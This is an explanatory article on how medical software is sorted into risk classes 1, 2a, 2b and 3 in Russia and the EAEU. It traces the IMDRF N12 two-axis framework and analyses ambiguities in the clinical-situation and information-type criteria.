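# Risk classes for medical software: how the clinical situation and the type of information decide between classes 1, 2a, 2b and 3

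## What a risk class is and why medical software needs its own rule

A risk class is a legal grade that reflects how much harm a medical device could do. It determines how strictly the authorities check the device before it goes on sale. Russia and the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), an economic bloc of Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia, use four classes, numbered 1, 2a, 2b and 3 from lowest to highest risk.

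Software with a medical purpose gets its class from a nine-cell table called the grid. One side is the clinical situation, in three categories from A (most serious) to C (least serious). The other is the type of information the software gives, from information that someone can act on at once to information that calls for no immediate action. Each combination has one class, but software that uses artificial intelligence is always in class 3.

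### Three basic terms

The phrase *software as a medical device* comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators whose guidance is binding only in countries that write it into law. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013) introduced the term to replace "standalone software". It covers software that has a medical purpose and achieves it "without being part of a hardware medical device". Software counts as part of a hardware device if the hardware needs it to do its medical job. An infusion pump, which feeds medicine into the body, cannot work without the program that drives its motor, so that program is part of the pump. A phone app on which a doctor reads MRI scans to make a diagnosis is a medical device in its own right, because the scanner works without it.

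Both examples come from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the framework from which the grid descends. Where the software runs makes no difference: a program that helps to find breast cancers may sit on an ordinary computer inside the imaging machine and still count. A program that merely encrypts a device's data, or books appointments, has no medical purpose and does not count. (Russia has a test of its own for this outer boundary, which turns largely on whether the program interprets data.)

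The *intended purpose* is the use that the manufacturer declares for the product in its specifications, instructions and other information. EAEU law has nearly the same definition and adds that the manufacturer must document the decision. Other uses that the code could serve do not count. For example, one company may offer a phone program that photographs a mole every month as a picture record, to add to what a dermatologist already knows. Another may offer much the same program as a tool that tells whether the mole is malignant. The IMDRF's 2014 framework ranks the diagnostic use higher. A company also cannot rely on a cautious manual while its advertisements promise more, because the IMDRF allows sales and marketing material to count as evidence of what the manufacturer intends.

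The EAEU's rules for ordinary devices use four *risk classes*. Under the Eurasian Economic Commission's *On amending the Rules for Classification of Medical Devices* (2023), a dressing that only covers a wound is in class 1 (low risk), a device that records X-ray images is in 2a (medium), a condom is in 2b (increased) and a breast implant is in 3 (high). Other countries also grade devices by risk, but not all use four classes. *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance* (Ho, 2023) lists three classes for the United States and China and four for the European Union.

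A risk class reflects a product's potential risk, which the Eurasian Economic Commission's *On Approval of Rules for Classification of Medical Products* (2015) defined as the possibility of harm when people use the product as the manufacturer intended, combined with the severity of that harm. The class follows from general rules for that kind of product, and nobody measures the individual product's risk first. Two programs with the same intended purpose and the same technology should therefore get the same class, even if one makes twice as many mistakes. Testing after classification measures how often a program errs. A device can have only one class, and where several of the rules for ordinary devices fit, the strictest one applies.

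### Who sets the classes, and the two routes to the Russian market

The Eurasian Economic Commission, the EAEU's executive body, writes the classification rules for the whole union. In Russia, the Health Ministry sets the national classes in its Order 4n of 2012, as amended. Roszdravnadzor, the Federal Service for Surveillance in Healthcare, registers medical devices and supervises them once they are in use.

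Developers must register medical software before selling it in Russia, and for now they can choose between two procedures. BRACE Law Firm's *Software as a Medical Device* (2026) describes the national procedure, which follows a government decree of November 2024 and assigns the risk class under Order 4n. The EAEU procedure follows a 2016 Commission decision, assigns the class under the EAEU rules and gives access to the union's common market. Both Order 4n and the EAEU rules contain the grid.

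The choice is temporary. The EAEU states had planned to end national registration at the start of 2026, but they feared a shortage of registered devices and signed a protocol to postpone this. 24.kg's *EAEU extends registration of medical devices under national rules* reported that the protocol would apply provisionally from ten days after signing, before every member had ratified it. According to the Ministry of Health of the Russian Federation's *Changes in Russian regulation of medical device circulation* (2026), national registration now stays open until 31 December 2027, and manufacturers can amend the files of nationally registered devices for a year after that. A company that starts work on a new product in December 2026 therefore has about a year to use the national route.

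### Two things that are not the risk class

Developers of medical software also see the words "risk" and "class" in other documents, with different meanings. The IMDRF points out that any classification groups things for a certain purpose. A laser has a protection class and an electrical device has an insulation class, but neither class indicates how closely a regulator should examine the manufacturer.

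A product's legal class is separate from the manufacturer's own risk analysis, which is covered by the international standard ISO 14971. In that analysis, the manufacturer lists the ways the product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For an app that calculates insulin doses, one risk might be a misplaced decimal point when the patient types in a meal, and the safeguard might be a limit on the dose the app will suggest. The limit makes the app safer but does not move it to a lower legal class, because the app still has the same purpose in the same clinical situation. For Russian registration, BRACE Law Firm lists the risk class as one item that the technical documentation must contain, and the list of risks with the methods for managing them as another.

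The software safety class is easier to mistake for a category in the grid, since it uses the same three letters. It belongs to IEC 62304, the international standard on how to develop and maintain medical software, which several post-Soviet states, Russia among them, adopted in Russian as EASC's *Изделия медицинские. Программное обеспечение. Процессы жизненного цикла* (2022) ("Medical devices. Software. Life cycle processes"; EASC is the Euro-Asian Council for Standardization, Metrology and Certification). The manufacturer asks what the software could contribute to in the worst case, and the answer decides how much of the standard's development work is compulsory. The letters run in the opposite direction to those of the grid:

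| Letter | Category in the grid: the clinical situation | Safety class in IEC 62304: the worst the software could contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gravest | No hazardous situation, or one whose risk stays acceptable thanks to safeguards outside the software |
| B | Middle | An unacceptable risk of harm short of serious injury |
| C | Mildest | An unacceptable risk of death or serious injury |

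A program that examines brain scans of emergency patients for signs of stroke is in category A for its clinical situation. Its safety class is probably C, because a wrong answer could kill a patient. The same set of documents can correctly contain both letters.

The safety class also follows different rules from the legal class. A manufacturer can lower it by adding protection outside the software, such as a hardware cut-off, an independent second program or a medical procedure that catches the error. Different parts of one program can have different safety classes if the manufacturer explains in writing why they are sufficiently isolated from each other. Software with no assigned safety class counts as C.

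These letters may eventually disappear. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces them with two levels, level I for class A and level II for classes B and C. But the draft received just under 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, expected no final draft before 2028 and perhaps no publication before 2029. Some members of the German standards committee are discussing whether manufacturers could bring back B and C within level II. Anyone reading a Russian or EAEU file in the next few years will probably see both sets of letters.

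### Why the rules for hardware fit software badly

The EAEU rules classify ordinary medical devices mainly by physical facts. Besides a device's purpose and conditions of use, the Eurasian Economic Commission lists six criteria: how long people use the device; whether it enters the body; whether it touches or is connected to the body; whether it goes in through a natural opening or by surgery; whether it acts on the heart, the central circulation or the central nervous system; and whether it uses an energy source.

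These questions make sense for a physical object. The longer a foreign object stays in the body, the more time there is for infection or tissue damage. A simple tube that goes into the body through a natural opening is therefore in class 1 if it stays in for no more than 60 minutes, 2a if it stays for up to 30 days, and 2b if it stays longer. The rule is milder for the mouth, the outer ear and the nose. Similarly, a treatment device that passes energy into the body starts in 2a and moves up to 2b if the kind of energy, its density or the part of the body makes it dangerous.

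The stroke program looks harmless on nearly all of the same questions, because it never enters the body, touches nobody, and sends no energy into anyone. It can still do harm through a doctor's decision. If it mistakes a bleed in the brain for a blocked vessel, a doctor who trusts the result may give a drug that dissolves clots, which can make the bleeding much worse. The EASC text of IEC 62304 also counts hazardous situations that software causes indirectly, for instance when misleading information prompts the wrong response.

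The severity of such an error depends on factors that the physical criteria leave out. If the patient is in danger and time is short, nobody may have the chance to question the result, whereas in a slow illness the doctor can repeat the measurement next week. The severity also depends on whether the doctor acts on the program's answer alone or weighs it with other findings. A wrong entry in a stored history of blood pressure readings is a nuisance, and the next reading will probably reveal it. The two sides of the grid are roughly based on these factors.

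The EAEU's first rules show what happens without a rule of this kind. The Eurasian Economic Commission's 2015 text treated stand-alone software as an "active" device, meaning one that runs on a source of energy. Software used with another device took that device's class. A CT scanner was in class 2b because it produces ionising radiation, while an ultrasound scanner, which sends non-ionising energy into the body, was in 2a. On a plain reading, a program that measured tumours would have been in 2b when it worked with CT images and in 2a when it worked with ultrasound, though a wrong measurement could mislead the surgeon just as badly in either case. The radiation hazard comes from the scanner, and the program does not affect it. BRACE Law Firm notes that under the present Russian rules, the class of software no longer depends on the class of the device it works with.

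Software also differs from hardware in how it is copied, run and updated. The IMDRF observes that software exists in numerous copies, often outside the manufacturer's control, that it may behave differently on different machines, and that manufacturers change it often and commonly leave users to install the updates. Unlike a defect in a single blunt scalpel, a faulty formula is repeated in every copy of the program. The grid doesn't include the number of users or the frequency of updates, so a program on ten computers gets the same class as the same program on ten million phones. The IMDRF's framework leaves manufacturers to deal with these matters when they design, test and maintain the product.

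Regulators had already faced the problem of grading information with laboratory tests. Like software, a kit that looks for a virus in a blood sample can do harm without touching the patient, when someone believes a false result. The current EAEU rules for such tests consider whether the result decides the diagnosis alone or together with other evidence, and how a true or false result would affect the patient and public health. In 2014 the IMDRF acknowledged that its software categories build substantially on the principles behind earlier device classifications, including the importance of the information and the skill of the user. Software still lacked a rule that put these considerations first and left out the questions about tubes, implants and radiation.

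## 2013 to 2014: the international two-axis framework

The IMDRF began to write such a rule in 2013. Medical software had become easy to distribute over the internet, and national regulators were handling it in different ways. In its definitions paper that year, the IMDRF said it wanted consistent expectations for such software and wanted to protect patients without slowing innovation. Gaffney (2014), in *IMDRF Proposes Framework for Regulating Device Software, Auditing Organizations*, quotes a July 2013 draft stating that existing regulations "do not readily translate" to the public health risks of standalone software. The final version in December softened this to "may not always translate".

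An official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led the working group. According to the National Law Review, the other members came from the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Japan and Sweden, from industry associations and from some interested companies. No Russian regulator is on that list, although the Russian grid derives from the group's work. The IMDRF published the finished framework on 18 September 2014 under the document number N12.

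### What N12 is and is not

The title of N12 describes it only as a "possible framework", and the FDA kept "possible" when it reprinted the table in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. The IMDRF states that N12 is not a regulatory classification, that it does not replace any country's existing scheme, and that regulators would have to do further work before using it for regulatory purposes. N12 sorts software into four categories, from I (low impact on the patient or public health) to IV (very high impact). The categories create no legal duties, so a country that uses the table must decide for itself what, for example, a manufacturer of category III software has to do.

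The first draft went further than the final version. Its title had "controls" in place of "considerations", and slides that the IMDRF working group presented in March 2014 recommended outside checks for each type of software. For the type with the highest impact, a regulator or other independent body would verify clinical effectiveness and compliance with the strictest requirements of IEC 62304, those for safety class C. For the two lowest types, the class A requirements would be enough. More than 700 comments arrived in April and May. The next version replaced the section on recommended controls and oversight with general advice to developers. The IMDRF slides of August 2014 still listed the goal that regulators build common controls into their own classifications.

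The draft also numbered its types in the opposite order to the final N12, with I as the highest. Gaffney's report of April 2014 therefore puts cancer diagnosis in type 1, while the final N12 would put it at or near IV.

### The first axis: what the information is for

To find a category, the manufacturer writes a definition statement, a structured account of the software's intended purpose. It covers the significance of the information to the healthcare decision, the state of the healthcare situation or condition, and the software's core functions. Only the first two determine the category. The description of core functions helps the manufacturer judge later whether an update has changed the software enough to need a new category.

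The IMDRF distinguishes three levels of significance:

| Level | What happens with the information | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Treat or diagnose | Someone uses it to take an immediate or near-term action | Treats, prevents or mitigates by connecting to other medical devices, medicines, general-purpose actuators or other means of giving therapy; or diagnoses, screens for or detects a disease or condition |
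| Drive clinical management | It guides the next diagnostic step or the next treatment | Supports the safe and effective use of a medicine or device; helps to predict the risk of a disease or to reach a definitive diagnosis; triages patients or identifies early signs |
| Inform clinical management | It triggers no immediate or near-term action | Sets out options for treating, diagnosing, preventing or mitigating a condition; or gathers relevant clinical information, for example about a disease, a drug or a population |

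The three levels differ in how directly the software's output leads to action. Their names can mislead, because diagnosis appears at all three levels. Software may make the diagnosis, help a doctor make it, or list the ways a doctor could make it.

In the March draft, the top level covered information that was the "sole determinant" of treatment or diagnosis, meaning its primary or only basis. *Principles of IVD Medical Devices Classification* (2008), written by the IMDRF's predecessor, the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), had already used the phrase for laboratory tests, to distinguish a result that was the sole determinant of a diagnosis from a result that was one of several determinants. The final N12 drops the phrase and defines the top level by how soon someone acts. A result can meet one criterion and not the other. A doctor may act at once on a result that is only one of five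 findings, or may wait a month and then rely on a single result.

The border between the top and middle levels is also blurred. Screening for a disease and detecting it belong to the top level, while identifying early signs of it belongs to the middle one. A program that marks a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray arguably does both, so the manufacturer's wording can move the product by one category.

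### The second axis: how grave the situation is

The other axis has three states, each with a general definition and a list of typical features:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| General definition | Accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration, or to limit harm to public health | Accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions such as a biopsy, or timely intervention is important to mitigate irreversible long-term consequences for a patient or public health | Accuracy is important, but not critical for interventions against irreversible long-term consequences |
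| Disease or condition | Life-threatening, including incurable states | Moderate in progression, often curable | Slow and predictable; perhaps incurable, but manageable |
| Treatment | Major | Not major | Minor and normally non-invasive |
| Time and error | Sometimes so urgent that the user may be unable to reflect on the output | Normally not urgent, so the user can detect a wrong recommendation | Mild interventions leave the user able to detect a wrong recommendation |
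| Intended patients | Fragile with respect to the disease, such as children or high-risk groups | Not fragile with respect to the disease | People who may not always be patients |
| Intended users | Trained specialists | Trained specialists or lay people | Trained specialists or lay people |

Much of the "critical" column comes from GHTF's 2008 rules for laboratory tests. GHTF described diseases that cause death or long-term disability, are often incurable or need major treatment, and need accurate diagnosis to protect public health. It called these diseases "serious", a word that N12 uses for the middle state.

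Lay people are less likely than specialists to notice a mistake, which makes the row on users look backwards at first. Under a note in N12, the manufacturer should treat a serious situation as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists. A blood-thinner calculator for patients at home could therefore move from the serious category to the critical one, while the same calculator in a clinic would not. The note does not cover non-serious situations, so an app that helps people manage mild hay fever by themselves stays in that category.

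The IMDRF lists the features without "and" or "or" between them, so it is unclear how many a product must have. *Regulating cancer risk prediction* (Granados Moreno, Knoppers and colleagues, 2023), a study of Canadian law, joins the features of a critical situation with "and". Read strictly, that would require a grave disease, a fragile population and trained users. But the note on lay users puts some software for untrained people in the critical state, so trained users cannot be a condition. N12 also counts a program that tells whether a skin lesion is malignant as critical, and its explanation mentions the danger of the disease but not a fragile population. The features therefore make more sense as signs to weigh together than as conditions that must all be met.

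### The table and the formula behind it

The two answers meet in this table, which gives the category and, in brackets, the level of impact:

| Situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives management | Software informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (very high) | III (high) | II (medium) |
| Serious | III (high) | II (medium) | I (low) |
| Non-serious | II (medium) | I (low) | I (low) |

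Under the framework, software that can be used in several situations takes the highest category that applies to any of them. Software that works as a module of a larger system, or exchanges data with a hardware device, keeps its own category. If an update changes the definition statement, the manufacturer must categorize the software again.

N12 gives the table as nine separate criteria, but a single formula reproduces it. Start at 4 and subtract one for each step down on either axis, without going below 1:

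category = max(1, 4 − *s* − *i*)

Here *s* and *i* are the number of steps down from "critical" and from "treat or diagnose", respectively, each 0, 1 or 2. Software that drives clinical management in a serious situation has *s* = 1 and *i* = 1, which gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, or category II. The lower limit matters only for software that informs clinical management in a non-serious situation, which would otherwise get 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, a category that doesn't exist.

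The framework assumes that the two axes count equally, so a low position on one makes up for a high position on the other. This is easier to see in the formula than in the table. Software that only informs in a critical situation gets category II, as does software that diagnoses or treats in a non-serious one. A program that lists treatment options for patients with septic shock therefore gets the same category as one that diagnoses a mild skin rash.

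Whether that is reasonable depends on how much each step reduces the expected harm. The formula subtracts, whereas the natural way to combine the probability of harm with its severity is to multiply them. Subtraction gives the same ranking as multiplication if every step, on either axis, divides the expected harm by the same factor. Suppose the factor is ten and the expected harm in the top left cell is 1. Informing in a critical situation is two steps along the top row, and diagnosing in a non-serious situation is two steps down the first column. Both then have an expected harm of 1/100, so the shared category is right.

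The situations range from life-threatening illness to minor complaints, so each step down in severity might divide the harm by 100, while each step down in influence might divide it by only 3. The informing program in the critical situation would then have an expected harm of 1/9, and the diagnosing program in the non-serious situation would have 1/10,000. Both would still be in category II, although their expected harms differ by a factor of more than a thousand. These figures are invented, but N12 contains no calculation showing that the true ones are closer to equal. The IMDRF later conceded part of this point in *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), where it allowed that different features of a product may carry "unequal weight".

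GHTF's 2008 rules for laboratory tests left less room for one factor to offset the other. They put first-line, confirmatory and supplemental HIV tests all in the highest class, even though a supplemental test provides only part of the evidence. In N12, by contrast, software for an equally grave condition drops from category IV to III if it only aids the diagnosis.

At the time, the US FDA's *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005), which the agency has since replaced, sorted software into three "levels of concern". The level was "major", the highest, if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, whether directly or through wrong or late information that a care provider acted on. If an omission from the septic shock program's list could lead to a death, the program would have been "major", though it is in the second-lowest category of N12. The levels determined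 only how much software documentation a manufacturer should submit, and were separate from the device's legal class.

There is still a case for N12 putting software in a lower category when it leaves the decision to a doctor. A doctor who receives a list of options has to choose one, and may notice that something is missing. Without this rule, nearly all software in an intensive care unit would end up in the top category, and the category would no longer help regulators decide what to examine most closely.

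### What N12 leaves out of the category

The IMDRF lists sixteen aspects of software and its use that can make patients more or less safe. The two axes take in several of them, such as the type of disease, the fragility of the patient and the influence of the output on treatment. Others have no effect on the category, including:

- the technology and the platform on which the software runs
- how far the user can see the inputs and methods
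- the complexity of the clinical model
- the strength of the clinical evidence
- the benefit compared with what doctors would do without the software.

The rigour of the manufacturer's development process doesn't count either.

The IMDRF's reason is that the category should follow from the intended purpose, which shows only some of these aspects. The rest depend on how a particular manufacturer has built a particular version. Platforms change constantly, and two companies with different skills can build the same kind of product in very different ways. N12 covers these matters in its general advice to manufacturers, whatever the category.

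Another argument for leaving quality out is practical. If good engineering lowered the class, a manufacturer could escape scrutiny by claiming the quality that reviewers are supposed to verify. Basing the class on clinical evidence would raise a similar problem, because a developer needs to know the class early to plan how much evidence to collect.

Because N12 leaves out technology, a program that follows a short list of written rules and a neural network trained on a million scans get the same category if both tell a doctor which kind of stroke a patient has had. The AI rule in Russia and the EAEU differs from N12 on this point.

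### How well the two axes stand in for risk

For software that supplies information, harm needs three things to happen. The software gives a wrong output, someone acts on it, and the action (or the failure to act) hurts the patient. So the expected harm from one use is roughly:

chance of a wrong output × chance that it leads to a wrong action × severity of the result

The situation axis mainly represents severity, and the information axis represents the chance that a wrong output leads to a wrong action. This match is only approximate. For example, time pressure is part of the situation axis, although N12 includes it because a hurried user is less likely to catch an error. Neither axis covers the chance that the output is wrong.

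One defence of this gap is that nobody knows how to calculate that chance. Engineers can measure the rate at which a metal part wears out across many copies, but a programming fault is systematic, meaning that it produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. According to FDA guidance reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software company, traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, so risk management should concentrate on the severity of harm. In 2025 the IMDRF still saw no broad agreement on a method, and suggested that manufacturers might set the probability of software failure to 1, as if the failure were certain.

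This defence works for programming faults, but much medical software also makes errors when the code runs as designed. A program that looks for an irregular heartbeat will miss some cases and raise some false alarms, and a clinical study can count both. The "known specificity" of the output, which is the share of healthy people whom the software correctly clears, is one of N12's sixteen aspects. For these errors, the practical justification about timing is better, because the developer usually has no such study when the class has to be settled.

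Because the category doesn't account for error rates, it can rank two finished products in the wrong order. Suppose a category IV program is wrong once in 10,000 uses and a category II program is wrong once in ten. If each step in the table is worth a factor of ten, the category II program does a hundredth of the harm per error but makes a thousand times as many errors, so its expected harm per use is ten times higher. A regulator could reply that a category is meant to show, before anyone has examined the product, how much damage an error would do, and that strict examination is part of why the category IV program errs so rarely. That is a fair answer as long as the category II program is also examined closely enough for someone to discover that it is wrong once in ten uses.

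N12 leaves the chance of error to the manufacturer's risk management, quality management and systematic engineering. The IMDRF adds that testing alone cannot show that software is safe, and it recommends that manufacturers keep collecting complaints and automatically detect errors after release. All of this is advice, so how well it addresses the chance of error depends on what each country makes compulsory.

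The category probably does least to capture the chance that a wrong output leads to a wrong action, because it relies on the role that the manufacturer declares. Software that aids a decision gets a lower category on the assumption that a person will weigh its output against other evidence. People are more likely to do this if they can see what the output is based on. N12 recommends openness about data and assumptions for this reason, but openness does not affect the category. The same part of N12 warns that users may come to rely on a program too much over time and stop questioning wrong results. A year or two after a hospital installs an aid to diagnosis, staff can in practice be treating its output as the diagnosis, yet the software will still be in the lower category because its definition statement has not changed.

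## 2020 to 2023: Russia and the Eurasian Economic Union write the grid into law

Russia made the N12 table binding law in 2020, and the EAEU did the same in 2023. Both kept N12's arrangement of cells but redefined the two axes, so some programs fall into a higher or lower class than they would under N12.

### How Order 4n got its software section

Russian specialists had discussed risk classes for software for some years before the Health Ministry acted. *About the definition of the classes of potential risk of medical software* (2017), published in a Russian medical computing journal, listed the problems of fitting software into the national list of device types and proposed risk classes with rules for choosing between them. Stolbov's *About the classification of risks of application of the medical software* (2019), in the same journal, expressed the IMDRF, EAEU and European Union rules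 as formal models and compared the classes each set assigned to the IMDRF's own examples.

A treaty also gave Russia a reason to follow the IMDRF. In January 2016, Russia ratified the agreement on common rules for medical devices in the EAEU. *Legal regulation of artificial intelligence software in healthcare in the Russian Federation* (Gusev, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) reports that this agreement provides for a coordinated policy based on IMDRF rules and recommendations.

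In February 2020, Roszdravnadzor issued a letter on which software counts as a medical device. On 7 July, the Health Ministry signed Order 686n, which added a separate section on software to Order 4n, as Gusev (2020) reports in *On the rules for registering software as a medical device in Russia*. The amendment took effect on 21 August. Astapenko, who headed the Roszdravnadzor division responsible for registration, presented the amendment to an IMDRF meeting that September in *New Aspects in Medical Devices Regulation in Russian Federation* (2020). Astapenko named two criteria, the type of information and the conditions of use, and said that the document followed IMDRF principles.

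Until then, Order 4n, like the EAEU's 2015 rules, had given an independent program used with a medical device the same class as that device. RegDesk, a company that sells software for regulatory work, notes that the ministry repealed this rule for both ordinary devices and laboratory tests. The ministry did not apply the new section to applications that companies had already filed to register a product or change its file.

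Even specialists were slow to absorb the change. Gusev, an executive at a Russian company that makes medical software, published a guide for developers on 2 October 2020. It names Order 686n as the source of the new section, but a later passage advises developers to use the hardware criteria until the authorities approve criteria for software. Those criteria had then been in force for six weeks. A few months later, Gusev and three co-authors, one of them from Roszdravnadzor's own testing institute, wrote that Russia had set the classes in line with IMDRF guidance. (Russian documents print the third class as 2б, with the Cyrillic letter, which is the same class as 2b.)

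### Three years with two different rules

The EAEU did not change its rules in 2020, so for about three years the same program could get one class under the national procedure and another under the EAEU procedure. The program that measures tumours on CT images was still in class 2b under the EAEU rules, like the scanner, but its class under Order 4n depended on the patients' situation and on what the doctor could do with the measurement.

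At first this affected almost nobody. According to Astapenko's slides of September 2020, only three medical devices of any kind had gone through EAEU registration. The timetable was the larger danger, because in early 2021 Gusev and colleagues still expected every member state to move to the common rules by January 2022. If the states had kept to that date, new Russian software would again have taken its class from hardware for nearly two years.

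Russia also adopted a national standard on risk categorization, GOST R 59766-2021, which has been in force since 1 October 2022. Its English title is the same as N12's, including the words "possible framework", but its Russian title drops "possible" and means roughly "basic approaches to risk categorization". The standard covers software as a medical device on any platform, but Order 4n still determines the legal class. A Russian developer may therefore find an IMDRF-style risk category in one document and a legal class in another, and the numbers may not agree.

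The Eurasian Economic Commission's Board rewrote the union's rules in Decision No. 65 of 23 May 2023. In a short notice, *Rules for classification of medical products depending on potential risk of use*, the Commission attributed the change to experience in enforcing the old rules and to changes in IMDRF documents on software and laboratory tests. It also hoped the new rules would make devices easier to obtain within the union and help local manufacturers export.

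The decision took effect 180 days after its official publication, so no earlier than 19 November 2023. The old rules still applied to applications filed on or before the effective date, whether for a new registration or to amend an existing one.

The Commission removed the 2015 sentence that made stand-alone software an "active" device. It also moved software out of the parts on ordinary devices and laboratory tests and into its own part, paragraphs 43 to 50. Under paragraph 43, a program's class no longer depends on the device it works with. In 2015 the opening description of risk covered harm to patients, staff and other people. Since 2023 it has also covered harm to public health and the environment, and public health is also in the definitions of all three categories.

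### The clinical situation: categories A, B and C

Paragraph 46 contains three criteria for each category. The Eurasian Economic Commission printed them as lists, but they line up in rows:

| | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of care | Emergency care: sudden acute illness, or a flare-up of a chronic one, that threatens the patient's life | Urgent care | Scheduled care: prevention, and conditions that do not threaten life, need no emergency or urgent care, and can wait for a time without harm to the patient |
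| Kind of treatment | Surgery or complex therapy, including deciding whether the patient needs them | Care without surgery | Care by non-invasive methods, or long-term care |
| Risk from the disease | High risk to public health, or high risk to the individual | Moderate risk to public health | Low risk to public health |

The table leaves out the explanation of urgent care because its official English translation is almost certainly wrong. In English, the Commission describes urgent care and emergency care in the same way, as care for sudden acute conditions "threatening the patient's life". If that were right, every case that met the first criterion for category B would also meet the first criterion for category A, so the category B criterion would have no effect.

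Article 32 of Russia's healthcare law, Federal Law No. 323-FZ of 2011, divides medical care into three forms. Emergency care is for sudden acute conditions that threaten life, urgent care is for the same kinds of condition without obvious signs of a threat to life, and scheduled care is for everything that can wait. The wording for categories A and C follows that article closely, including the clause about delay, so the wording for B probably should too. The English translation probably dropped "without obvious signs of". The Commission adopts its decisions in Russian, so a developer with a borderline product should work from the Russian text.

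On this reading, a program for suspected heart attacks is in category A, one for a child with a high fever and earache is in B, and one for planning a routine check-up is in C.

The second row has a different problem, because all non-invasive care is also care without surgery. Read literally, nearly everything in category C therefore meets a criterion for category B as well. The row makes sense as a ranking, with surgery and complex therapy at the top, care that enters the body without surgery (such as an examination with an endoscope through the mouth) in the middle, and care that stays outside the body at the bottom. The Commission does not define "complex therapy", so a company with a program for, say, combined drug treatment has to argue whether the term applies.

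The Commission put no "and" or "or" between the three criteria, so it is unclear how many a program must meet. The IMDRF had left the features in N12 unconnected in the same way. BRACE Law Firm joins the matching criteria in Order 4n with "or", which is the more natural reading. If all three were necessary, software that diagnoses a deadly infection would fall outside category A unless it also related to surgery or complex therapy.

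Because the criteria are joined by "or", a program can meet criteria in different categories. Cataract surgery is normally scheduled, and a few weeks' delay rarely does harm, which points to category C. But a program that helps to decide whether the patient needs the operation also meets the surgical criterion for category A. Under paragraph 49, software that fits more than one category goes into the higher class. In N12, by contrast, treatment counts towards a critical situation only if it is "major", and even then it is one feature among several.

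The last row has no category for moderate risk to the individual patient. Individual risk appears only in category A, where it must be high, and the other two categories refer only to public health. Kidney stones, for example, are painful and sometimes dangerous, but not contagious. Read literally, the third row puts a program for kidney stones in C unless the stones count as a high individual risk, though the first two rows may still raise it to B or A. For laboratory tests, the same rules grade the two risks separately, so that class 2a, for instance, is for medium risk to the individual and low risk to public health.

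That part also gives some guidance on what "high" means, which the Commission does not define for software. It puts tests for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer in class 2b, the class for high individual risk or medium public risk. Cancer does not threaten public health the way an epidemic does, so these tests must be in 2b because of the risk to the individual. Since the disease is the same, cancer should presumably also count as a high individual risk for a program that reads scans.

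### The type of information

Paragraph 48 has one definition for each type:

- Information of the **first type** needs no clarification or addition for an informed clinical decision, *and* it indicates a need for immediate and timely action.
- Information of the **second type** needs clarification or addition before anyone can make an informed clinical decision.
- Information of the **third type** does not indicate a need for immediate action.

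The law only numbers the types of information. The short labels "crucial", "requiring clarification" and "long-term" do not appear in the EAEU rules and have no legal force. "Long-term" also describes the third type poorly, because that type includes results that can wait a few days, and because "long-term care" is a criterion for category C of the clinical situation.

The definitions combine two separate questions: whether the information is enough for the decision, and whether it calls for action now. Two questions with two answers each give four cases, and the Commission provided three types:

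| | Calls for immediate action | Does not call for immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for the decision | First type | Third type |
| Needs clarification or addition | Second type | Fits both the second and the third type |

The bottom right case is probably common. Suppose a program uses yearly blood tests to estimate how fast a patient's kidney function is declining. The doctor will want other findings before changing the treatment, and there is no hurry. The information fits the second definition because it is incomplete and the third definition because it is not urgent.

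The choice between the second and third types makes no difference in category C, where both lead to class 1. In category A it decides between 2b and 2a, and in category B between 2a and 1. The cautious answer is the second type, because paragraph 49 requires the highest class when several types are possible. But paragraph 49 seems to be about software that produces several kinds of output, and here one output fits two definitions. A developer could also argue that if incomplete information never counted as the third type, very little would, since doctors supplement most of what they read.

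That last point is a problem for the first type as well, because doctors hardly ever act on a single output. They consider even a clear scan together with an examination and the patient's history. If "needs no addition" meant that the doctor would look at nothing else, almost no software would belong in the top cell of the grid. The phrase works better if it refers to one particular decision. For example, clot-dissolving medicine is only possible if a stroke comes from a blockage rather than a bleed. A program that reliably tells the two apart supplies what that decision needs, although the doctor must still check other things before giving the drug.

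### The same cells, with a different information axis

Paragraph 44 contains the grid itself. The N12 category from the same position is in brackets:

| | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 3 (IV) | 2b (III) | 2a (II) |
| Category B | 2b (III) | 2a (II) | 1 (I) |
| Category C | 2a (II) | 1 (I) | 1 (I) |

Category IV corresponds exactly to class 3, III to 2b, II to 2a and I to 1. The formula from N12 therefore still works if 4, 3, 2 and 1 stand for classes 3, 2b, 2a and 1. The numbers are easy to confuse because the Russian class 3 corresponds to category IV, not category III. Only one of the nine cells leads to class 3, but software with artificial intelligence is put in class 3 whatever its cell.

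Russia and the EAEU adopted N12's pattern and its assumption that a step on one axis counts for as much as a step on the other. However, their grid bases the levels of the information axis on sufficiency and urgency instead of purpose. The purposes in N12 are to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, and to inform clinical management.

Urgency was already a criterion in N12, where the top level is for information used for an "immediate or near-term" action. Sufficiency is closer to "sole determinant", a phrase from laboratory tests that the IMDRF dropped after its first draft and replaced with urgency. Russia and the EAEU have in effect restored the dropped criterion and kept urgency, so information must now meet both criteria to reach the first type.

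Both changes can move a product. The placements below are plain readings of the two texts, for programs without artificial intelligence:

| Program | N12 | The grid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells which kind of stroke an emergency patient has had | Critical, diagnoses: IV | A, first type: 3 | None |
| Tells whether a mole is malignant, with a biopsy to follow | Critical, diagnoses: IV | A, second type: 2b | One step down |
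| Diagnoses a mild skin rash without further tests | Non-serious, diagnoses: II | C, third type: 1 | One step down |
| Lists treatment options for septic shock | Critical, informs: II | A, second type: 2b | One step up |

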